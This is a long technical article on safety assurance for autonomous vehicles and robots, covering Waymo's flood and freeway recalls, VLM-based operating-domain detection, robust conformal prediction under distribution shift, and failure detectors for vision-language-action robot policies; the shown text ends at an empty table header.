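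Stopping is not always the right manoeuvre either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no response is safe in every situation and warns that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in rising water may float away.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

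As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation", in effect the ODD, to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, but did not correct the car's response to water. All the affected vehicles had the remedy by the end of 20 April.

This was a sensible first step because Waymo could apply it within hours, without waiting for new software. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings with a "considerable" threat level were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. A rule that kept cars off vulnerable roads during such warnings could have prevented the accident without any improvement to the car itself.

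The remedy relies on forecasts and maps, which are only indirect evidence of water on the road. On 20 May a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the authorities had issued an advisory. The Next Web concluded that Waymo's weather monitoring, which relies partly on official alerts, had no signal to act on. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main, where a weather limit would not help.

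Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times during the Atlanta storm. First it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars were getting through in the shallower one, and an agent had to reverse it again.

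Her account suggests a different failure from the one in San Antonio, because a car that enters water at normal speed has probably not recognised the danger. The first incident also shows that the minimal risk manoeuvre can fail in a flood, because the place where a car would normally pull over may be under water too. A backup in a Simplex architecture has the same problem when it relies on the same broken assumption as the main controller.

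The San Francisco storm of 18 November tested the approach again. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports 58.7 mm of rain in the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane.

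*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. The car avoided the error made in San Antonio, but it blocked one of the only passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse. Stopping may have been the safest choice for the passenger, but it could have been a serious hazard for an ambulance behind the car.

These cases also show the limits of changing an ODD from a control centre. Suspending service prevents new trips, but a car already on the road when the water rises still has to get itself to safety. Waymo can reduce the number of such cars by suspending service earlier, but this means cancelling more trips. It did this on 23 November, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. ahead of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

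Waymo does not appear to have released the permanent remedy. In its May letter, NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended recall report, but no such report appeared to be public by early December 2026.

### Other conditions that caught the fleet

In December 2025, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after a power outage caused its robotaxis to block streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) compares the outage with the later floods but doesn't explain why the cars stopped, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the situation or recognised it but could not decide how to proceed.

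Closed freeway lanes led to both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's June decision to recall 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 events. In the six in Phoenix, cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, all on 18 May, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

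The June remedy addressed both with a software update that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the vehicles had the update by 29 June, and Waymo had already begun to return to the freeways.

The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo then stopped freeway operations nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month, so the interim measure was again to narrow the operational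 design domain (ODD). Press accounts of the filing do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and entered anyway.

Waymo filed a second recall of 4,488 vehicles the same day, over a failure to follow directions from police officers. It had finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May collision that led to the recall. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but once passing traffic hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, it moved forward and hit another vehicle.

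An earlier recall involved a similar mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

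In both cases the car detected the condition and responded correctly at first, so a test that checked only whether it stopped would have missed the fault. A monitor for conditions like these needs a rule for when a restriction ends as well as when it begins. For instance, the car could stay stopped until an officer waved it on or a remote assistant confirmed that the intersection was open. However, this rule would leave more cars stopped in the road unnecessarily.

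### Can a vision-language model read the operating conditions?

Loba and colleagues' first claim requires a vehicle to recognise every condition named in its ODD. Building a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and written instructions, might recognise many conditions without special training, and engineers could add a new condition by describing it in words.

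In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 232 conditions and features that can affect automated driving, including 12 kinds of weather, 55 road markings and 42 "trigger conditions" such as signs that are hard to read. They collected ten photographs of each, 2,320 in all, and counted how often a model correctly named the condition or feature shown.

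GPT-4o's performance depended heavily on its instructions. When it received all 232 labels in one list, it found the right one in 40% of the images. Dividing the work among five prompts, each telling the model to act as an expert in one category, raised the figure to 59%. Asking the model in each of these prompts to reason through specific visual criteria before answering raised it to 73%. But when the model had to identify the type of road first and then choose from the labels that suited it, the figure fell to 22%, because a mistake about the road led to a mistake in the label.

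With the best instructions, the four models performed as follows:

| Model | All conditions | Weather | Trigger conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% | 65% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% | 26% |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the conditions. Ünal and colleagues consider that too many for a model that serves as a car's only ODD sensor, since a missed condition could let the car drive where it isn't safe. They consider the models useful for offline work, such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct the errors. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

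The photographs were also easier to interpret than what a car sees on the road. Ünal and colleagues selected images that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, while a car may have to recognise a flooded underpass at night through a wet lens. The weather scores come from only 120 images, so the differences among the top three models' scores could be due to chance.

The first test did not measure false alarms, but a second one did, using street photographs with broader, more familiar categories such as roads, buildings and standard signs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the features, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false report could trigger a needless fallback, which is hazardous in dense traffic.

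Better detection of road conditions might have helped in Atlanta, where the car apparently did not recognise the water. It would have helped less in San Antonio, where the car detected the flood and still drove into it.

### What 170 million miles can show about rare conditions

Waymo's overall safety record is good. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the company's figure of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. It also summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles, in which property damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily injury claims 92% less frequent than for the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

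Crash reports support this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks predict. Researchers can make these comparisons only for companies that publish their mileage.

But such averages depend mostly on ordinary driving. Suppose one mile in 100,000 crosses a flooded road. If the injury rate on those miles were 100 times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.1%, which no study of this kind could detect.

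Under the same assumption, only about 1,700 of the 170.7 million miles would have been on flooded roads, so the record contains little direct evidence about them. Even if nobody had been hurt on those miles, and the miles were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 injuries per 1,000 flooded miles, with 95% confidence (3/1,700).

Injury statistics can also omit dangerous failures. Both San Antonio cars were empty, so neither incident counts as an injury, although a passenger in the second car could have drowned. Waymo now tries to keep its cars off the road when it expects flooding, so further mileage will add little evidence about how they behave on flooded roads.

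## Statistical guarantees that allow for shift, tested on a robot arm and a simulated crowd

Like Waymo's safety record, any statistical guarantee is limited by the conditions in its data. With robust conformal prediction, engineers state how much conditions may change after deployment, then widen the safety margin until the guarantee holds for every change up to that size. Researchers have tested the method in simulation on a robot arm, a drone swarm and a vehicle steering around moving obstacles.

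### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for robots partly because it works with any prediction software and any distribution of errors. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. To bound its error, engineers take four steps:

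1. They run the predictor on K recorded cases that they did not use to train it, and measure the error in each.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They choose an acceptable failure probability δ and calculate p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
4. They use the p-th smallest error as the bound C.

With K = 100 and δ = 0.10, (K + 1)(1 − δ) is 90.9, so the bound is the 91st smallest error. If that error is 0.40 m, the pedestrian will be within 0.40 m of the predicted position with at least 90% probability.

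The proof ranks the new error with the 100 old ones, from smallest to largest. If they all come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. It is within the bound if it takes one of the first 91, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest error as the bound would give only 89.1%, which is why the formula uses K + 1 instead of K.

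This 90% is an average over all the data sets the engineers might have collected. A bound computed from only 100 errors will usually have a true success rate between 84% and 95%. Li and colleagues recommend a stricter form of guarantee, with separate probabilities for an unlucky data set and an unlucky run. Lindemann and colleagues note that conformal prediction can also provide guarantees of this form.

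### Where a shift breaks the argument

The counting argument requires the new error to be equally likely to take any rank among the recorded errors. If pedestrians start to walk faster, the new error is more likely to rank among the largest. If every error grows by a quarter, the 0.40 m bound holds only where the old error would have been 0.32 m or less. If 80 of the 100 recorded errors were that small, the success rate falls to about 80%, and the calculation does not show the change.

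Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measured this effect on nine standard data sets. They set the bounds to succeed 95% of the time, then weighted some test cases more heavily to imitate a change in conditions. The bounds often fell short of 95% even when the change was small, sometimes by a wide margin. Researchers can easily overlook the problem because they usually split one data set at random into calibration and test parts, so the two parts match.

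Shifts also occur when people try to avoid them. Cauchois and colleagues cite a project that built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. The accuracy of published models still fell on the new sets, by 3% to 15% for one benchmark and by more than 11% for the other.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Engineers need a way to measure a shift before they can correct for it. The simplest measure is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. If ε is 0.05, an event that had a probability of 90% before the shift still has at least 85% after it.

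"The next error is within the bound" is such an event, so a shift of ε lowers the guarantee from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − ε at worst. To restore the 1 − δ guarantee, engineers set the bound at level 1 − δ + ε. With K = 100, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so they use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st.

The table shows how the bound grows with ε when δ is 0.10. The last column assumes exponentially distributed errors with a mean of 0.2 m.

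| Shift allowed for (ε) | Error used as the bound, out of 100 | Fewest past errors needed | Typical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91st | 9 | 0.46 m |
| 0.05 | 96th | 19 | 0.60 m |
| 0.08 | 99th | 49 | 0.78 m |
| 0.09 | 100th | 99 | 0.92 m |
| 0.10 | None | – | No finite bound |

Once ε reaches δ, no amount of data can guarantee a finite bound. A total variation distance of 0.10 means that up to 10% of runs could change completely, with errors of any size. Those runs alone would use up the whole failure allowance.

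A 10% risk is far too high for a machine that could injure someone, but guaranteeing a lower risk requires more data and limits the method to smaller shifts. At a failure probability of δ = 0.001, the method can tolerate only shifts below 0.001, and allowing for a shift of 0.0005 takes at least 1,999 recorded errors.

Cauchois and colleagues developed the robust method for a family of distances. For each distance, they show that the worst case over all permitted distributions is an ordinary quantile of the old errors at a higher level. Their theorem does not cover total variation because it requires a distance that more steeply penalizes outcomes that become much more likely than before. The short argument above covers total variation.

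Robust conformal prediction is the statistical counterpart of Mitsch and colleagues' proof for reduced braking, with wider bounds in place of longer stopping distances.

### Predicting rule violations

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues used the method to predict whether a machine will break a rule later in its task in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured values over time. For example, an STL rule can require an aircraft to stay at or above 60 feet at every time step from 0 to 105, or a robot to reach its goal at some point in a given period.

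Each rule also has a margin, called its robustness. For the aircraft, the margin is its lowest height minus 60 feet, so a negative margin means the aircraft has broken the rule. When several rules apply at once, the overall robustness is the smallest of their margins.

The direct method predicts the rest of the run and calculates the machine's margin from that prediction. It then subtracts a conformal bound on how much earlier predictions overestimated the margin. If the predicted margin is 12 feet and the bound is 8 feet, the true margin is at least 4 feet with the chosen probability. If allowing for a shift raises the bound to 13 feet, the lower limit falls to −1 foot, and the monitor can no longer rule out a violation.

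This result doesn't show which rule is at risk, or when. The indirect method first bounds the individual predictions, then calculates the worst margin those bounds allow. One version bounds the machine's position and speed at each future step, and another bounds the margin of each basic condition. An operator could then see, for instance, that a robot is likely to exceed its speed limit two seconds from now.

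In a simple test, Zhao and colleagues generated flights by adding random noise to the height of one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the recorded flights and 3.5 feet for the new ones. They aimed for 80% coverage, meaning the true margin would be at or above the predicted lower limit in 80% of flights. Over 50 repetitions with 100 new flights each, the direct method reached this target only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it even without the correction because they were already more cautious.

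Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift at 0.142 by measuring the distance between the distributions of prediction errors under the two noise levels. The total variation distance between complete flights is much larger and comes to about 0.74, because the noise levels are easy to tell apart over 106 heights. That is far above δ = 0.2, so using it would give no finite bound. Measuring prediction errors instead is legitimate because a quantity calculated from a run can't differ more between the two conditions than the runs do.

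### The robot arm

In the main test, a simulated Franka arm picked up a 3 cm box, showed it to a human inspector and put it down at a target. The arm had to bring the box within 0.2 m of the target and within 0.9 m of the inspector, and keep it at or below 0.6 m/s whenever it was that close to the inspector. For the new conditions, Zhao and colleagues shifted the 20 cm square in which the box could start by 1 cm along both axes, so the box started outside the original square in about one new run in ten.

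The monitor used the first 400 steps of each run to predict the other 516. With 1,500 recorded runs, an 80% target and an estimated shift of 0.051, the correction raised the direct method's bound from the 1,201st smallest error to the 1,278th. Zhao and colleagues write that the uncorrected bound cannot deal with the shift, but they show the coverage only in histograms, without averages. If their estimate of the shift is right, the uncorrected bound's coverage can't have fallen below about 75%. Both corrected indirect methods exceeded 80% coverage.

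The indirect methods have improved since Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) introduced them in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. That version did not allow for shift and divided the failure probability equally among the future steps. With 13 steps and δ = 0.2, each step would get 0.015, which is too small to give a finite bound under the shift of 0.076 that Zhao and colleagues allowed for in their indirect tests. Zhao and colleagues instead divide each error by a typical error for its time step and bound the largest ratio in the run, which needs only one failure probability.

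The test left out every run in which the arm failed to place the box near its target. It therefore can't show how the monitor would perform if changed conditions made the arm drop the box, the kind of failure an operator would most want to predict.

The coverage guarantee limits the share of all runs that break a rule without an alarm, not the share of violations that the monitor misses. If δ is 0.2 and the arm breaks a rule in 5% of runs, the monitor could miss every violation and still meet its target. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would satisfy it.

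### A swarm of drones

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups of machines. In the simulation, 5, 7 or 10 drones flew past 14 obstacles. The new rules can also describe connections within the group. For example, one drone always had to have a fast link to a drone at or below 50 m, because only low-flying drones could reach the observer on the ground.

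The recorded flights used a reference speed of 6 and the new flights a speed of 5.9. With five drones, the uncorrected direct method again fell short of the 80% coverage target. With the correction, coverage was centred above 80% for rules about a single drone.

This slowdown of less than 2% produced an estimated shift of 0.172 for the single-drone rules, close to the limit of 0.2. A slightly larger change in speed might have left no finite bound. Total variation is a severe measure because it measures how many runs have changed but not by how much.

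Zhao and colleagues also compared three kinds of neural network for predicting the flights, this time with a 70% target and 100 test flights. The direct method's coverage was 69%, 78% and 87%, and the one-point shortfall is small enough to be chance. The least accurate network had the highest coverage, but its lower limits were so low that they barely reflected how individual flights went.

Both indirect methods covered 100% of the flights with all three networks. The target was 70%, which suggests they were too cautious, and a monitor with such low limits will raise more false alarms. The version that bounds positions was also slow, taking 3.1 seconds per flight with five drones and 7.8 seconds with ten, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the direct method.

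### Planning with synthetic errors

A wide bound is often the result of calibrating on data from the wrong conditions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, therefore replace the fixed set of past errors with synthetic errors that suit the current conditions. They assume that the robot can measure some quantity that reflects how its surroundings have changed, such as traffic density or visibility. The robot then plans its path as follows:

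1. Before deployment, engineers record prediction errors in several environments, together with the value of the measured quantity. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate errors typical of each value.
2. In operation, the robot watches the people or vehicles around it for a short time and measures the quantity.
3. The diffusion model generates several hundred errors for that value, and the software calculates the usual conformal bound C from them.
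4. The software adds a margin r, because the synthetic errors will not match the real ones exactly.
5. The robot plans a path that avoids a region around each predicted position, with a radius based on C + r. It carries out the first command, then plans again.

The margin r is based on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how much any error can grow, whereas total variation limits how many runs can change. If C is 0.4 m and no error grows by more than 0.1 m, a bound of 0.5 m is enough, even if every error has changed. The bound is always finite, but r must cover the worst case. If a few pedestrians might suddenly move 2 m further than predicted, r may have to be about 2 m for everyone.

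In the simulation, one vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with a crowd of only two moving obstacles, one of which came towards it in its own lane. The experiment measured the obstacles' average sideways speed. In the ten test environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original data and headed for different positions across the corridor. Data from five of the environments were used to train the diffusion model.

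Rahaman and colleagues aimed for at least 90% coverage and compared four planners. They chart the violation rates but describe them only in words:

| Calibration | Result when the vehicle planned only once |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of original data | Frequent safety violations |
| Synthetic errors, no margin | Some violations |
| Synthetic errors, margin estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety |
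| Synthetic errors, margin calculated from the diffusion model's error | Near-perfect safety |

Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when obstacles left their predicted regions, because the vehicle could correct its course. Both planners with a margin kept their near-perfect safety and 90% coverage in all ten environments. The guarantee requires only 90% safety, so the planners were more cautious than necessary, although Rahaman and colleagues do not consider them overly conservative.

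Computing time could be a problem on a real vehicle. Planning took 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors raised this to as much as half a second. The simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so generating a new set of errors could take up to four steps.

The calculated margin is also not fully justified. The guarantee requires a limit on the farthest any error moves, but the formula for the margin limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a kind of average of how far the errors move. Suppose all the synthetic errors are 0.3 m, while one real error in five is 0.7 m and the rest are 0.3 m. The 2-Wasserstein distance is about 0.18 m, so the bound would be 0.48 m and would fail 20% of the time instead of 10%. This did not happen in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

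### Who knows the size of the shift?

Both methods require engineers to know or limit the shift before they can trust the bound. In the arm test, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from 800 runs in the new conditions, which was reasonable for their stated purpose of checking the theory. But a team that already had those runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need the correction.

A robot that has just entered a new environment has far less data. Suppose its bound is meant to fail on 10% of runs and has failed on 4 of the first 20. The failure rate may have doubled, but a bound that still worked as intended would fail 4 or more times in 20 runs about 13% of the time. Enough further runs would show which is the case, but the robot would be exposed to any added risk during those runs.

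Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice, as engineers do in robust control. Cauchois and colleagues estimate plausible shifts from existing data, using a method they call well motivated "but still heuristic". In either case, the bound is guaranteed only if the shift is no larger than ε, and the choice of ε needs an engineering argument to support it.

A team that is unsure can choose a large value, but then the robot may be unable to move. Suppose a pedestrian is walking down the middle of a corridor, and the walls keep the robot's centre within 0.9 m of the pedestrian's path. If the robot must keep 0.3 m clear of the pedestrian and the prediction bound is 0.4 m, it needs 0.7 m and can pass. With a bound of 0.8 m, it needs 1.1 m and has to wait. Rahaman and colleagues' safety theorem applies only if the planner can find a permitted path at every step, so there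 is no guarantee if a wide bound blocks every path.

### What the measured quantity leaves out

Synthetic calibration reduces the need for a large margin, but only if the measured quantity captures what has changed. The corridor test suited the method because the environments differed mainly in how far the obstacles moved sideways, and the vehicle measured their sideways speed. The measured values hardly overlapped between the ten environments, so the vehicle could easily tell the environments apart.

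Real pedestrians can change in ways that such a measurement does not detect. People who drift steadily across a corridor may have the same average sideways speed as people who walk straight and occasionally dart to one side. The diffusion model would generate the same errors for both groups, though the second group is much harder to predict. Wibowo and colleagues' mirrored camera is an extreme case of this problem.

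The test also stayed close to familiar conditions, since four of the five environments that Rahaman and colleagues kept out of training lay between two that they had included. For a value with no data, they propose estimating r from the nearest values that have data. This works if behaviour changes smoothly from one value to the next, but it gives no protection if a crowd behaves in an entirely new way.

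The robot can also cause a shift itself. If pedestrians step aside or stop when it approaches, their movements depend on its plan, and a new plan will produce new errors. Rahaman and colleagues leave this problem to later work, along with surroundings that change several times during a run.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Some planners avoid having to estimate the shift by adjusting the bound as they go. In adaptive conformal prediction, the software checks after each prediction whether the error stayed within the bound. It then updates the failure probability that it uses to calculate the next one:

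δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − mₜ)

Here δ is the long-term target, δₜ is the value in use at step t, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. The value of mₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.045, which widens the bound, and each success raises it by 0.005, which narrows the bound. One miss therefore cancels out nine successes, and over a long period the bound fails about 10% of the time, however the surroundings change.

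Rahaman and colleagues object that this guarantee covers only the average over time and does not ensure safety at each moment. A robot that spent nine minutes in a quiet corridor without a miss, then one minute in a crowd where every prediction failed, would still meet its 10% target. In practice the bound would widen after the first few misses in the crowd, but a single miss can cause a collision.

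## Failure detectors for robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into robot movements. It usually plans a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the model plans again from new images. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) cites evaluations in which such models completed 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones.

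Engineers don't prove these robots safe in advance. A proof needs a model of the system small enough to analyse, but a VLA model can have about three billion parameters, and even Henzinger and colleagues' small neural certificate took too long to verify in full. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the robot must do, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats as the first step of any formal method. Nobody has such a statement for every kitchen in which a robot might work. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from monitoring.

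### How SAFE scores a task in progress

SAFE is a failure detector that reads the VLA model's internal features. When Gu and colleagues plotted these features for one model, those from failing runs fell in the same region whatever the task. The detector works as follows:

1. Engineers run the robot on a set of tasks and label each run a success or a failure. They don't have to mark when it went wrong.
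2. At each step, the software copies the features e from the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into movements.
3. A small network g, with one or two layers, turns the features into a number between 0 and 1. The software adds these numbers up as the task goes on, so the failure score is sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)). Another version replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.
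4. Engineers use successful runs kept out of training to set a conformal threshold for each moment of the task. A new successful run should stay below it throughout with probability 1 − α.
5. If the score crosses the threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. In four simulated tests on tasks it had not seen, the summing version had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The summing version also performed best in an experiment on a physical arm, which used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks.

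### What the threshold does not promise

With α = 0.2, at most 20% of successful runs should trigger an alarm if they resemble the calibration runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet this limit, so the threshold doesn't ensure that the detector catches failures.

An alarm doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of failure either, although Gu and colleagues' phrase "nominal confidence" could suggest it. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the correct formula:

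Pr(failure | alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

π is the share of runs that fail, β is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and α is the actual false-alarm rate. If 10% of runs fail, and the detector catches 60% of those failures but raises false alarms on 20% of successful runs, only one alarm in four is correct.

The calculation also stops at the alarm. It gives no reason to think that the robot will be safe once it has stopped.

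### SAFECAST and its altered scenes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to make SAFE more reliable under distribution shift by giving it altered runs in advance, which they call a contrast set. In simulation, they added objects irrelevant to the task or used a chatbot to reword the instruction in three ways. They then ran the VLA model again, because even a harmless change can alter its movements. For training, they rejected runs in which the arm followed almost the same path as in a run they already had.

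The experiments used different conditions for preparing the detector and for testing it. Plain SAFE used only source runs, from the original tasks, for training and calibration. SAFECAST added contrast runs to both steps. The simulated deployment test used a different set of altered scenes, with 2,406 runs for each VLA model. On a physical Franka arm, the deployment runs included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The separation was less strict there because the physical contrast set already contained a few new objects and tasks.

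The table's F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and is averaged over thresholds from α = 0.1 to 0.9. The area score is the area under a curve that plots failures caught against false alarms over the same thresholds. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are VLA models.

| Test | F1, alarm on every run | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
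|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, physical | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, physical | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE on both scores in all four tests. Three of the four gains in area were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest, for OpenVLA, was not, because it varied too much between repetitions.

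These areas can't be compared with Gu and colleagues' AUC of 0.78, because they cover only the false-alarm rates that the chosen thresholds produced. If a detector's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 50% over those thresholds, its area can't exceed 0.4. Some of SAFECAST's gain could therefore come from a wider spread of false-alarm rates.

Both detectors did poorly in the physical tests of π0, with a lower F1 than a rule that raises an alarm on every run. That rule would be useless in practice, and it scores well only because about 58% of the runs failed and F1 gives no credit for raising no alarm on successful runs. But the detectors also missed most failures at strict settings. At α = 0.1, SAFE's F1 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30, which means SAFE caught roughly one failure in ten and SAFECAST one in five, if their alarms were at least as accurate as random ones.

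Physical runs are also hard to collect. The source calibration set for π0 had only 14 successful runs, too few for an ordinary conformal threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/15, or about 7%.

### Changes that still defeat the detectors

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST may still fail when a change is outside its contrast set. To widen the set, they tried dim and coloured lighting, red, blue and marble tabletops, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Pooling these variations generally produced a worse detector than the original extra objects and rewordings did, although the area for π0 improved.

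In another test, the goal was also reversed, and the robot was told to put the bowl anywhere except on the plate. The success rate of π0 fell from the 90% range to the 50% range, apparently because it often ignored the negation and carried out the familiar movement. Training and calibrating the detectors on these runs didn't generally improve detection either.

The SAFECAST averages don't show which physical changes caused the most missed alarms. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) tested different kinds of change separately, with another detector. Their detector makes four copies of the VLA model with small random changes to its weights, and measures how much the copies and the original disagree about the next movements. In simulation, its AUC averaged 0.92 when objects had a new colour, texture or size,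 but 0.84 when the surroundings changed or the objects moved.

The hardest case was a set of tasks with moved objects, in which the robot succeeded 21% of the time. Lee and Har's detector had an AUC of 0.64 on these tasks. A detector that measured how unfamiliar the features were scored 0.37, worse than guessing.

### Watching the plans instead of the features

A failure detector can compare a robot's successive plans without access to the model's internals. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that a robot may plan to pass an obstacle on either side, but should not keep switching between the two. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the mean squared difference between each new plan and the previous one over the period both cover. They also measure the size of the planned movements, because oversized corrections often precede a failure.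 A network with about 24,000 parameters converts both numbers into a probability of failure.

Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe had an average AUC of 0.74 on new tasks in four simulated tests, compared with 0.65 for the summing version of SAFE.

Podolinsky and colleagues found the opposite when they tested both methods on a larger simulated benchmark. They scored each detector by the share of failures it caught by the time they occurred, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. On new tasks, ActProbe scored between 14% and 23%, the recurrent version of SAFE between 30% and 41%, and VLA-TuG, their own feature-based detector, between 39% and 47%.

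The two studies used different tasks and measures, but the kind of failure may also explain part of the conflict between their results. In the larger benchmark, 37% of failures involved the wrong object. A robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong bowl has consistent plans, so a detector that looks for inconsistent plans could miss the failure.

Replanning can also be harmless, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes raising an alarm only when the inconsistency persists. Its running average keeps 90% of the old value at each step, so the average takes seven steps to reflect half of a sudden jump. At 0.4 seconds per step, as in the larger benchmark, that is a delay of 2.8 seconds.

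### When the monitor's own guarantee fails

SAFE, ActProbe and *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) use different signals, but all three calibrate their alarm thresholds on successful runs recorded beforehand. The resulting limit on false alarms is itself a design-time guarantee that a distribution shift can void, so the regress objection to the runway monitors applies here too.

Podolinsky and colleagues applied SAFE's calibration method to VLA-TuG's scores in 14 experiments on the larger benchmark, each with some tasks held out. "In time" means no later than the moment of failure.

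| False-alarm limit | False alarms, known tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, known tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
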